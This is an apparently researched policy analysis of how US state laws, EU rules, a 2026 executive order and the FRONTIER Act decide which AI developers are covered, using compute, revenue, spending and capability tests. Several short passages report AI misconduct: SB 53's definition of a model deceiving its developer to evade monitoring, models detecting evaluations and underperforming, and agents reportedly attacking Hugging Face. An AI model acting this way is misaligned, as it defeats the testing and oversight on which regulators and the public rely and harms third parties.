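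The European count excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It includes the compute the teacher used to generate answers, but only if those answers aren't publicly accessible. This amount is small. Generating 4.3 billion tokens with R1 takes only about 3 × 10^20 operations, or several times that if DeepSeek discarded many attempts. California's definition doesn't mention teachers, but its most natural reading also excludes their training compute, because a student trained on another model's text is a different model, not a modified version of the teacher.

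There are practical reasons for leaving out a teacher's compute. A student model's developer usually doesn't know how much compute went into another company's teacher model, and may not even know that the student had a teacher. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek writes that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those models' knowledge. If a law added the full compute of every teacher, almost any model trained on recent web text could exceed the threshold. A narrower rule could apply only when a developer deliberately trains on another model's outputs, but a regulator would then have to prove intent.

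Proof of distillation is already in dispute. In 2026 US developers alleged that competitors, including Chinese companies, had distilled their models without permission. DeepSeek's paper, which predates those allegations, states that the company did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of V3's pre-training, which is narrower than denying all distillation. The dispute does not affect a compute trigger, because the student model's compute count is the same whether or not the teacher model's owner gave permission.

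Distillation has limits as a route to dangerous models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) works out when distillation takes less compute than ordinary training, which depends largely on whether a teacher already exists. A developer that has to train a large teacher to get one small student needs compute for both, while a developer that can use someone else's teacher needs compute only for the student. DeepSeek adds that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. So somebody usually has to build a strong model first, and a trigger that covers the teacher can give a government early warning of what students will soon be able to do. But R1, the teacher in DeepSeek's case, was far below 10^25, so neither it nor any of its students would have exceeded a threshold.

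*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models and included R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B among its examples from March 2025. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report came out, excludes both. QwQ-32B would have needed about 520 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The report had advised legislators to prepare for replacing the metric as well as changing the threshold.

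### Too many models above the line

While capable models appear below a fixed threshold, more and more models also pass it. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast how many would do so. It starts by projecting that the world's total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure averages a detailed projection of 3.4-fold growth, given three times the weight, with the 6.3-fold growth seen from 2017 to 2023. The forecast assigns 40 percent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

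It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. About 90 percent goes to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, about 9 percent to those in the next factor of ten, and so on. The largest single run takes between 5 and 50 percent of the total. The forecast draws these uncertain quantities at random, fills each size range with models until its compute runs out, and repeats the exercise 1,000 times. The medians are cumulative:

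| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The ranges are wide. For 2028, the 90 percent interval runs from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and from 45 to 148 above 10^26. The method's intervals for 2020 through 2023 contained every actual count, but those years were also used to set up the method, which makes this a weaker check. The data cover only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. The number of models that must be reported in Europe could still be smaller, because the forecast includes models offered only outside Europe.

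When the forecast appeared, about 30 public models were above 10^25 and 2 were above 10^26. A year later, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold within months, which fits the forecast rise from 45 to 77 models during 2026. The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 is harder to check because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. It may prove too high if other companies do what OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5 and shift compute from ever larger training runs to reasoning.

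*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also considers a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Every three months, for example, a regulator could cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing one. If the largest run had used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Under this rule, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, although the 90 percent interval runs from 6 to 35. If the threshold were about a third of the largest run, the median would be 6 to 8 models a year, and if it were about a thirtieth, 20 to 24.

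A small agency could plan for a steady number of reports. The rule also avoids a weakness of Hooker's proposal to examine the top 5 or 10 percent of models, because many small models from hobbyists would not change the threshold. But if one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations while its competitors stayed at 3 × 10^26, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and only that company would have to report its next model. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may want to keep secret.

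A relative threshold makes sense if society's defenses improve along with the best models, because a model far behind the frontier then poses little risk and its developer need not report. If defenses don't improve, the rule has the same flaw as Europe's rising standard for high-impact capabilities: it stops covering models that are still dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A relative threshold would rise at that rate, while the compute needed for a given capability falls perhaps threefold a year. A model exactly at the threshold one year could have an equally capable successor the next year that uses a fifteenth of the compute needed for coverage.

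## 2025 and 2026: revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois

A compute threshold measures one model at a time, whether it is fixed or moves with the frontier. A law can instead measure the company that builds the models, for instance by its revenue, staff or research spending. Two publications from mid-2025 disagreed about whether laws should do this. A few months later, California enacted a test that neither had recommended, combining a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold of $500 million. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same two thresholds.

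### Measuring the company

In the report that Governor Newsom requested after his veto, Bommasani and colleagues sort possible triggers by what they measure, and give a precedent from another field for each:

- **The developer**, for example its number of employees. American workplace-safety rules exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping certain injury logs.
- **The cost of the model**, in compute or money. The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of a pollutant.
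- **The model itself**, for example its score on a test of finding software flaws. Product-safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million.
- **The model's impact**, for example its number of commercial users. The European Union applies a test of this kind to online platforms.

Their default advice is to choose the test that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to shield start-ups can exempt firms with few employees or little revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse should apply based on how models perform in evaluations of the dangerous ability. By that advice, a revenue test suits the first purpose much better than the second, because revenue mostly shows whether a company can afford to comply.

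They also compare triggers by how early a developer can apply them, how easy the quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Revenue does well on all three. A company knows last year's figure soon after the year ends, accountants have settled rules for it, and listed companies publish it. Outside checks matter because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders couldn't tell whether they were exempt or breaking the law.

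Even so, the report cautions against general tests of company size. DeepSeek had shown that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by measures such as headcount. A size test might also cover large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. The report also advises against using training compute alone, except at most as an easy first filter. It finds tests of dangerous abilities and real-world impact more promising, but there was no agreement on which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it.

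Requiring both revenue and compute, as California does, solves only one of these problems. A retailer trying out AI stays outside the law because it has not trained a model above 10^26 operations. But a small company with a risky model can also stay outside if either its revenue or its compute is below the threshold.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same developments. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. They propose applying the law to the large companies that build the most advanced models, instead of trying to sort the models themselves.

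Their main reason is that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model. They also imagine a developer that has both a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model trained on data containing that knowledge. Together, the two could create a risk that neither creates alone, and a test applied to each model separately would miss it.

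Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect operations to become harder to count. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts. It is also unclear whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning after release, or whether the law should cover a much smaller model trained with a better architecture that a covered model designed. States could answer these questions differently, so one might cover a model that another does not. Developers would have a reason to stop just short of the threshold, and regulators would have to audit them to check whether they had crossed it, with little gain in safety.

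They compare AI companies to banks. American law regulates many financial firms as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. It approves drugs one by one because the manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug riskier once it has left the factory.

Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They expect such a test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the group of leading companies, which they put at five to ten in the United States, changes more slowly than their models do.

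This is a good argument for rules on security, staff vetting and internal governance, which have no natural connection to the number of operations in a training run. It also supports disclosure rules, since a regulator can ask a company about all its models without knowing beforehand which are dangerous. A spending threshold does less to close the coverage gap, because a company could train a model above the American compute threshold and remain uncovered if it spent little on other research. At the 2024 rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $125 million, an eighth of the sample threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold because it spares start-ups and lets a government with few experts concentrate on the leading companies.

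Research spending is also hard to define. The sample statute counts only work meant to produce models with broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and people could easily disagree about which work qualifies. A company whose data center serves both researchers and customers would have to divide its cost between the two uses, and many private companies don't publish their research spending. The sample statute also doesn't combine the spending of related companies, so a group could spread its research across several subsidiaries.

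Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a possible compromise that would use a model threshold to decide which companies are covered, then apply the duties to those companies' risky activities in general. California's bill had roughly this form in July 2025.

### How SB 53 got its revenue test

California's SB 53 had no revenue test at the start of July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on July 16. The bill defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer's duties applied to all its foundation models, whatever their size. The developer could leave some models out of its safety protocol, but it had to explain how it decided that they posed no material catastrophic risk.

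The committee's amendments added a revenue threshold of $100 million, the figure Anthropic had used in a transparency proposal nine days earlier. The committee presented the change as a response to the California report's doubts about compute. That is a strange response, because some of those doubts concern risky models that a compute threshold misses, and adding a second condition can only exempt more developers. The amendment did serve the committee's other stated aim of not burdening smaller start-ups.

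The same amendments would have added a small capability trigger, requiring a developer to tell the attorney general the first time one of its models crossed certain capability thresholds the developer had set for itself. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* (2025) analysis listed further changes, which the committee said were made to address opponents' concerns. The table shows the main ones.

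| | Early July | After the July amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Covered developer's models | All foundation models | All foundation models | Only those above 10^26 |
| Power to change the definitions | Attorney general, from 2027 | Attorney general, from 2027 | Legislature, with yearly recommendations |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
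| Maximum civil penalty | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million |

All three versions use compute to help identify the covered company, but the enacted law also uses it to limit which of the company's models the duties cover. Later amendments split the duties into two tiers, so companies above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold kept some of the duties.

Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected. In a letter quoted in the September analysis, they wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek and the California report. The groups also opposed the bill's fines and reporting deadlines, so they were not asking for a stricter law overall. But their point about coverage is sound, and acting on it would mean covering more developers.

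Anthropic supported the bill and defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That may justify a compute threshold but not the revenue test, which affects only companies that have already trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations.

The July draft had already limited the attorney general's power, so the loss of that power matters less than it might seem. Under the draft, the attorney general could not have extended the law to poorly funded developers or to those well behind the frontier. But if the attorney general found that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he or she would have had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly.

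In the enacted law, the California Legislature replaced that duty with the finding, mentioned earlier, that less advanced models and those of smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need another law. The law does not require any official to monitor whether this happens. The Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the law directs it to keep the definitions focused on models at the frontier and on "well-resourced" developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reads this instruction broadly and expects that the department could propose tests based on capability. Only the Legislature could adopt them. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, contrasts this yearly reassessment with the European Commission's power to amend its thresholds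 directly.

### What each tier owes

Under the enacted text, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or has started training one that is meant to exceed 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, so the revenue test only narrows the group that meets the compute test. A company with $100 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no obligations under the act.

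| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of a large one |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow a framework; review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report on releasing a frontier model | Website, contact channel, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework |
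| Internal use of frontier models | None | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | None |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework |
| Employees who handle safety risks | Do not silence or punish them for reporting serious dangers; tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person reporting |

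Only large frontier developers face the act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the act sets no fine. An employee can sue a frontier developer of any size over retaliation. The attorney general might also be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices, although the act doesn't mention that option.

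The duty to report incidents is narrower than its name suggests. A "critical safety incident" must involve a frontier model and take one of four forms:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
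- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce such behavior.

Only the last of these can happen without any harm. The July draft counted any theft of a model's weights as an incident. Under the enacted law, a developer has to report such a theft as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe follows.

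Even within a covered company, the duties apply only to models above the compute threshold. Suppose a large frontier developer trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and later a separate reasoning model with 5 × 10^25, and the second model is better at breaking into computer networks. The company's framework need not cover the second model, its release requires no report, and the law encourages but does not require the company to report incidents involving it. Such a case is plausible. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release, and they doubt that OpenAI's mini models exceed 10^26 operations.

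There are two partial exceptions. If the developer makes the new model by fine-tuning the larger one, the original training counts toward the new model's total, so the new model is also a frontier model. The whistleblower chapter has no compute threshold for models, so employees responsible for handling safety incidents can warn the attorney general about a smaller model that poses a specific and substantial danger. The state depends largely on such warnings for these smaller models.

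### New York and Illinois

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, counts three states that have enacted laws requiring frontier safety frameworks. New York's legislature was the first to pass a bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version was stricter than California's SB 53 in several ways. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers had to report incidents within 72 hours, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for repeated ones. But unlike SB 53, it did not let officials recommend changes to the definitions each year.

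The RAISE Act as passed had no revenue test. A model counted as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, the same two conditions as in SB 1047. The act's duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

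The distillation clause would have had a modest effect. At $1.25 per 10^18 operations, its $5 million cost condition corresponds to 4 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, which would cost roughly $3,000. A student model of that size would meet the condition only if its original training also counted. That training, on 36 trillion tokens, would have cost about $8.6 million. The teacher also had to be a frontier model, which R1 was not, so R1's students fell outside the clause regardless of cost.

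The spending requirement for developers limited the clause further. A company that spent $6 million on distilling a competitor's model, and trained no other frontier models, would have fallen far below the required $100 million and had no obligations under the act. The clause mainly reached the smaller models of companies that the act already covered. That coverage is still useful because SB 53 leaves out those models unless their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

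Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. California's definition of a frontier model has no clause on distillation. If New York adopted that definition in full, a distilled model now counts only when its own cumulative compute exceeds 10^26 operations, and the state removed a distillation provision that it would have done better to repair.

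New York has added a requirement that covered companies register with the state. This does not change who is covered, but if a company that seems to be training very large models has not registered, officials can ask it why. In California, they might have to wait until the company releases a model or has an incident. Registration does not help officials identify companies that nobody suspects of training such models.

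Illinois's SB 315 uses the same two thresholds and adds audits from 2028. California's legislators dropped audits from their bill that would have started in 2030. Auditors could catch a covered company that fails to follow its own framework, but they are unlikely to find a developer that wrongly believes it is below a threshold, because it would not commission an audit. If auditors also check how a company counts its computing operations, they could discover frontier models that it has left out.

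The three states use the same numerical thresholds, but the Center for Data Innovation warns that legal definitions of frontier models may diverge further over time. Even if no legislature changes a threshold, each state's officials and courts could count operations differently, for example in how they treat the failed runs and synthetic data that Ball and Ramakrishnan ask about.

### Applying the revenue test

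The table applies California's law to five hypothetical developers. For comparison, it also applies Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test of $1 billion in research spending. Every developer except the last has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Status in California | Status under the research-spending test |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales that spends $2 billion a year on research | Lower tier | Covered |
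| Start-up with $10 million in sales and $200 million in research spending, owned by a group with $10 billion in revenue | Large frontier developer | Not covered, unless the group's other research counts |
| Company whose revenue rises from $100 million last year to $800 million this year and which spends $1.5 billion on research | Lower tier until January | Covered |
| University with $8 billion in revenue and $200 million in AI research spending | Large frontier developer, if the act applies to universities | Not covered |
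| Technology company with $50 billion in revenue and $2 billion in research spending, whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations | No duties | Covered |

Safe Superintelligence is a real example of a laboratory without sales. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024, and it raised billions of dollars from investors, planning to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. Money from investors is not revenue. The act doesn't define "gross revenues", so a lawyer could argue that interest on the money counts, but at 4 percent interest a laboratory would need more than $12.5 billion in the bank to pass $500 million from interest alone.

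If such a laboratory trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would have fewer obligations than almost any other frontier developer. It would have to report critical incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect its employees' right to report dangers. But the release report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a laboratory that released nothing would not have to publish anything. It also would not have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, which are required only from large frontier developers, even though its model would be used only internally.

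For now, the revenue test mostly exempts developers with low revenue but substantial funding. A developer that can pay about $125 million for a training run can also afford to write a safety framework, so the usual defense of a revenue test, that small companies cannot afford to comply, does not apply. That defense will become stronger as computing gets cheaper and companies with less money begin to cross the compute threshold.

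The affiliate rule works better because a large group cannot avoid the upper tier by putting its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. This definition also covers sister companies, so an investment firm that controls both an AI start-up and a supermarket chain would have to add the supermarkets' revenue to the start-up's.

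Whether another company's revenue counts toward a developer's total then depends on control, which the act does not define. A technology company that owns 30 percent of a start-up and supplies all its chips may have great influence over it without controlling it. In that case the technology company's revenue does not count, and the start-up can remain in the lower tier. The act is also unclear about when an acquisition changes a developer's tier. If a group with $10 billion in revenue buys a frontier developer in March, the most natural reading is that the group's revenue from the previous year counts and the developer moves into the upper tier immediately. The developer could argue that the two companies were not affiliates in that year and that the change should wait until January.

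The test can lag a fast-growing company's revenue by months. Suppose a developer earns $20 million in January and its monthly revenue then rises by 20 percent each month. Its total for the year passes $500 million in October and reaches about $790 million by the end of December. In December alone it earns about $149 million, a rate of nearly $1.8 billion a year. If its revenue in the previous year was below $500 million, it remains in the lower tier until January 1. Until then, it could release several frontier models without publishing a risk assessment for any of them. The delay gives the company a predictable deadline and time to write a framework. But fast growth may well follow the release of a much more capable model, which is when a risk assessment would be most useful. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test partly avoids the delay by including planned spending for the current year.

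SB 53 has no exemption for universities, and a large one can take in billions of dollars from tuition, research grants and hospitals. If the act treats that income as gross revenue, and a public university as a "person", a single training run above 10^26 operations would make the university a large frontier developer, subject to stricter rules than Safe Superintelligence. New York's act as passed exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

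Few universities could pay for such a run today, but SB 53 itself calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would make large-scale computing easier for researchers to obtain and would belong to the University of California if possible. The university could then need a full safety framework for a research model, while a private laboratory with an equally capable model and no customers would not.

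## 2026: federal proposals and designation by capability

A law based only on what models can do would treat universities and private laboratories alike, regardless of revenue. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order with this kind of trigger. It lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how good at cyberattacks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose whether to take part. In Congress, the leading House bill kept the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but changed the financial test, and several later bills would make testing compulsory.

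### Ability, test and pass mark

To write a capability trigger, legislators first choose a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a defended computer network or guiding an untrained person through making a known pathogen. Each ability needs its own test, because a law that tested only for hacking would miss a model that is dangerous only in biology.

The test needs a pass mark. Suppose the law covers any model that completes at least half of 50 simulated break-ins. The result then depends on how many attempts the testers allow. If a model has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

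1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

This model would complete about 5 of the 50 break-ins with one attempt per task, which would leave it outside the law, but about 33 with ten attempts, enough for the law to cover it. The difference is usually smaller in practice because real attempts are not fully independent, as GPT-4o's small gain from 64 tries at each question showed. Tools, time and prompting also affect the score, so a developer that controls all of these can largely determine the result.

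Luck also matters near the pass mark. A model that succeeds on 55 percent of such tasks on average will still complete fewer than 25 out of 50 in about one test in five. If its developer could run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the model would escape coverage almost half the time. The law could require developers to report every result and to use a longer test. With 500 tasks, the chance that this model scores below half falls to about 1 percent, but someone would have to build 500 realistic break-in tasks.

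The law must also specify who runs the test and when. A developer can test throughout training and knows its model best, but it benefits from a low score. A government agency or outside evaluator has less reason to want a low score but needs access to the model. A test during training may miss abilities that the developer adds later. A test just before release leaves little time to act on the result, and it comes too late if the developer has already used the model internally for months.

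The threshold score on a capability test should depend on the duties it triggers. If developers only have to include a model that reaches it in a confidential report, a false alarm does little harm and legislators can set the threshold low. If developers can't release a model that reaches it, legislators will probably want a higher threshold, and developers will have much more reason to dispute the test or train a model to do badly on it.

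### The regulator's missing information

A capability trigger is circular, because the regulator needs disclosure to learn who must disclose. If the law requires reports only from developers whose models have a dangerous ability, a developer that never tests for that ability can truthfully say it knows of none. The European Commission faces this problem when it considers designating a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Something other than a capability test therefore has to start the process.

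One option is a low compute threshold that triggers only testing. Every developer above it would run a standard test and submit the result, and only those whose models scored too high would have to adopt a safety framework and meet the other heavier duties. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts of about 32 new models passing 10^25 operations during 2026 and about 17 passing 10^26. A testing threshold of 10^25 would therefore add roughly 15 models a year to those already covered by the American threshold of 10^26. If a round of tests cost an illustrative $1 million per model, the extra tests would cost $15 million a year. They would be worth the money if they had more than a 1.5 percent chance each year of preventing an incident that did $1 billion in damage.

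That is a reasonable tradeoff, but the threshold would still not cover DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train. Legislators could lower it again, but that would mean testing many more harmless models. They would still depend on developers to count their operations honestly.

Incident reports avoid this circularity because they are triggered by an event and can apply to models of any size. Victims can also report. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems on July 16, 2026. OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). However, incident reports come after something has gone wrong. That may be early enough for cyberattacks, where a small break-in can give warning of a large one, but the first incident with an engineered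 pathogen could be catastrophic.

Employees can warn a regulator earlier, including about a model that their company has not released. California's whistleblower chapter covers these warnings regardless of the model's compute, as long as they come from a frontier developer's safety staff. Whistleblowing works best when the company has run tests and is hiding bad results, because staff at a company that has avoided testing may have only a suspicion to report.

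A warning from a victim or an employee helps only if the regulator can order a test. California's officials cannot order one under SB 53. The European AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, so it can more easily follow up a tip about an obscure developer.

### The June order and the NSA's threshold

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and others.

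Because the order contains no compute or revenue threshold, it could cover a small company's efficient model and exclude a giant company's mediocre one. Its trigger comes closest of the American triggers to measuring danger directly, but it measures only the danger from hacking. The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or models that evade human control, so a model that could help make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

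The order gives the NSA director almost no criteria beyond the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities". It does not name the tasks, number of attempts or level of success that would count as too dangerous, and it sets no schedule for reviewing the threshold. It does not require anyone to publish the threshold, the results or a list of covered models. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model qualifies without learning why. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

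There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer could train its model to fail a published test, and publishing a detailed set of break-ins might help attackers. But a classified threshold does badly on California's criteria for a good definition, because developers cannot tell in advance whether it covers them and outsiders cannot check. The government could publish the kinds of task it uses and the number of models it has designated while keeping the tasks themselves secret.

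The order also calls for the same officials to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and could help choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public release.

The order leaves the circularity in place, since the government tests the models that developers bring to it and nothing happens to a developer that never asks for testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the order as "voluntary in form" but considers the institutions it creates significant. It calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Developers may also have commercial reasons to take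 part. Designation could bring customers as well as scrutiny, because another section directs CISA to help hospitals, banks and utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or a requirement to get permission before release. This limits what officials can do under that section, but Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep their powers under other statutes. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) had written in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the administration's practice had moved far from the order's text in six months.

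### Companies that grade their own models

Leading developers already apply their own capability thresholds to real models. OpenAI classifies models by cyber capability, and its top level is "Critical". On August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations.

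Given these dates, a law that applied once a developer could no longer rule out a dangerous ability would have taken effect 27 days before the release, while one that required a positive finding would have taken effect only two days before. If a government wants something like the 30 days in Trump's order, it should choose the first wording, even though some developers would then report models that turn out to be harmless.

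Anthropic's judgements about chemical and biological weapons were less clear-cut. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These statements are compatible because a model can significantly help an expert team without reaching that threshold. But a regulator might have considered such help enough to require a report.

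A law could require each developer to report when a model crosses one of the developer's own thresholds. An amendment to California's SB 53 would have required this, but legislators dropped it. The requirement would add little work, since developers already check their models against these thresholds. But if crossing a threshold brings new duties, the developer has a reason to set it higher or to interpret the evidence in its own favor. The requirement also wouldn't reach companies that have never set a threshold.

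The companies' scales also cover different dangers. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks and Anthropic's CB-2, for example, can't be used to rank the two companies' models by risk. Even two thresholds for the same danger could rely on different tests, with different tools and numbers of attempts. A common trigger would need at least one test that every covered developer runs in the same way, though developers could keep their own thresholds for deciding on safeguards.

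A high score on a sound test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it does not. The model may detect that it is being tested and underperform, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Testers may also fail to find the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability. High scores can therefore bring models under the law, but a single low score should not remove a model from coverage if there are other signs of danger, such as a very large amount of training compute or a serious incident.

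### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill uses compute and money to determine who is covered. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft's main duties would have applied to frontier-model developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, a scope similar to that of state laws. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, H.R. 9925, on July 23.

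Saxena writes that this bill would set obligations according to what a system can do. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not quite support that description. The bill keeps California's compute-based definition of a frontier model and sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, together with those of their affiliates:

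| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must meet both financial conditions to move up a tier, and according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for them. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, cosponsor Scott Franklin said the spending test would keep the bill focused on a handful of companies and spare start-ups.

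These tests handle several of the earlier hypothetical developers better than California's do:

| Developer | Status in California | Status under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales that spends $2 billion a year on AI | Lower tier | Lower tier, unless other income exceeds $50 million in three years |
| Start-up with $10 million in sales and $200 million in yearly AI spending, owned by a group with $10 billion in revenue | Large | Lower tier, unless the group's other AI spending brings the total to $1 billion |
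| Company whose revenue rises from $100 million last year to $800 million this year and which spends $1.5 billion on AI | Lower tier until January | Large once its three-year spending reaches $1 billion |
| University with $8 billion in revenue and $200 million in yearly AI spending | Large, if the act applies to universities | Lower tier |
| Technology company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations | No duties | No duties |

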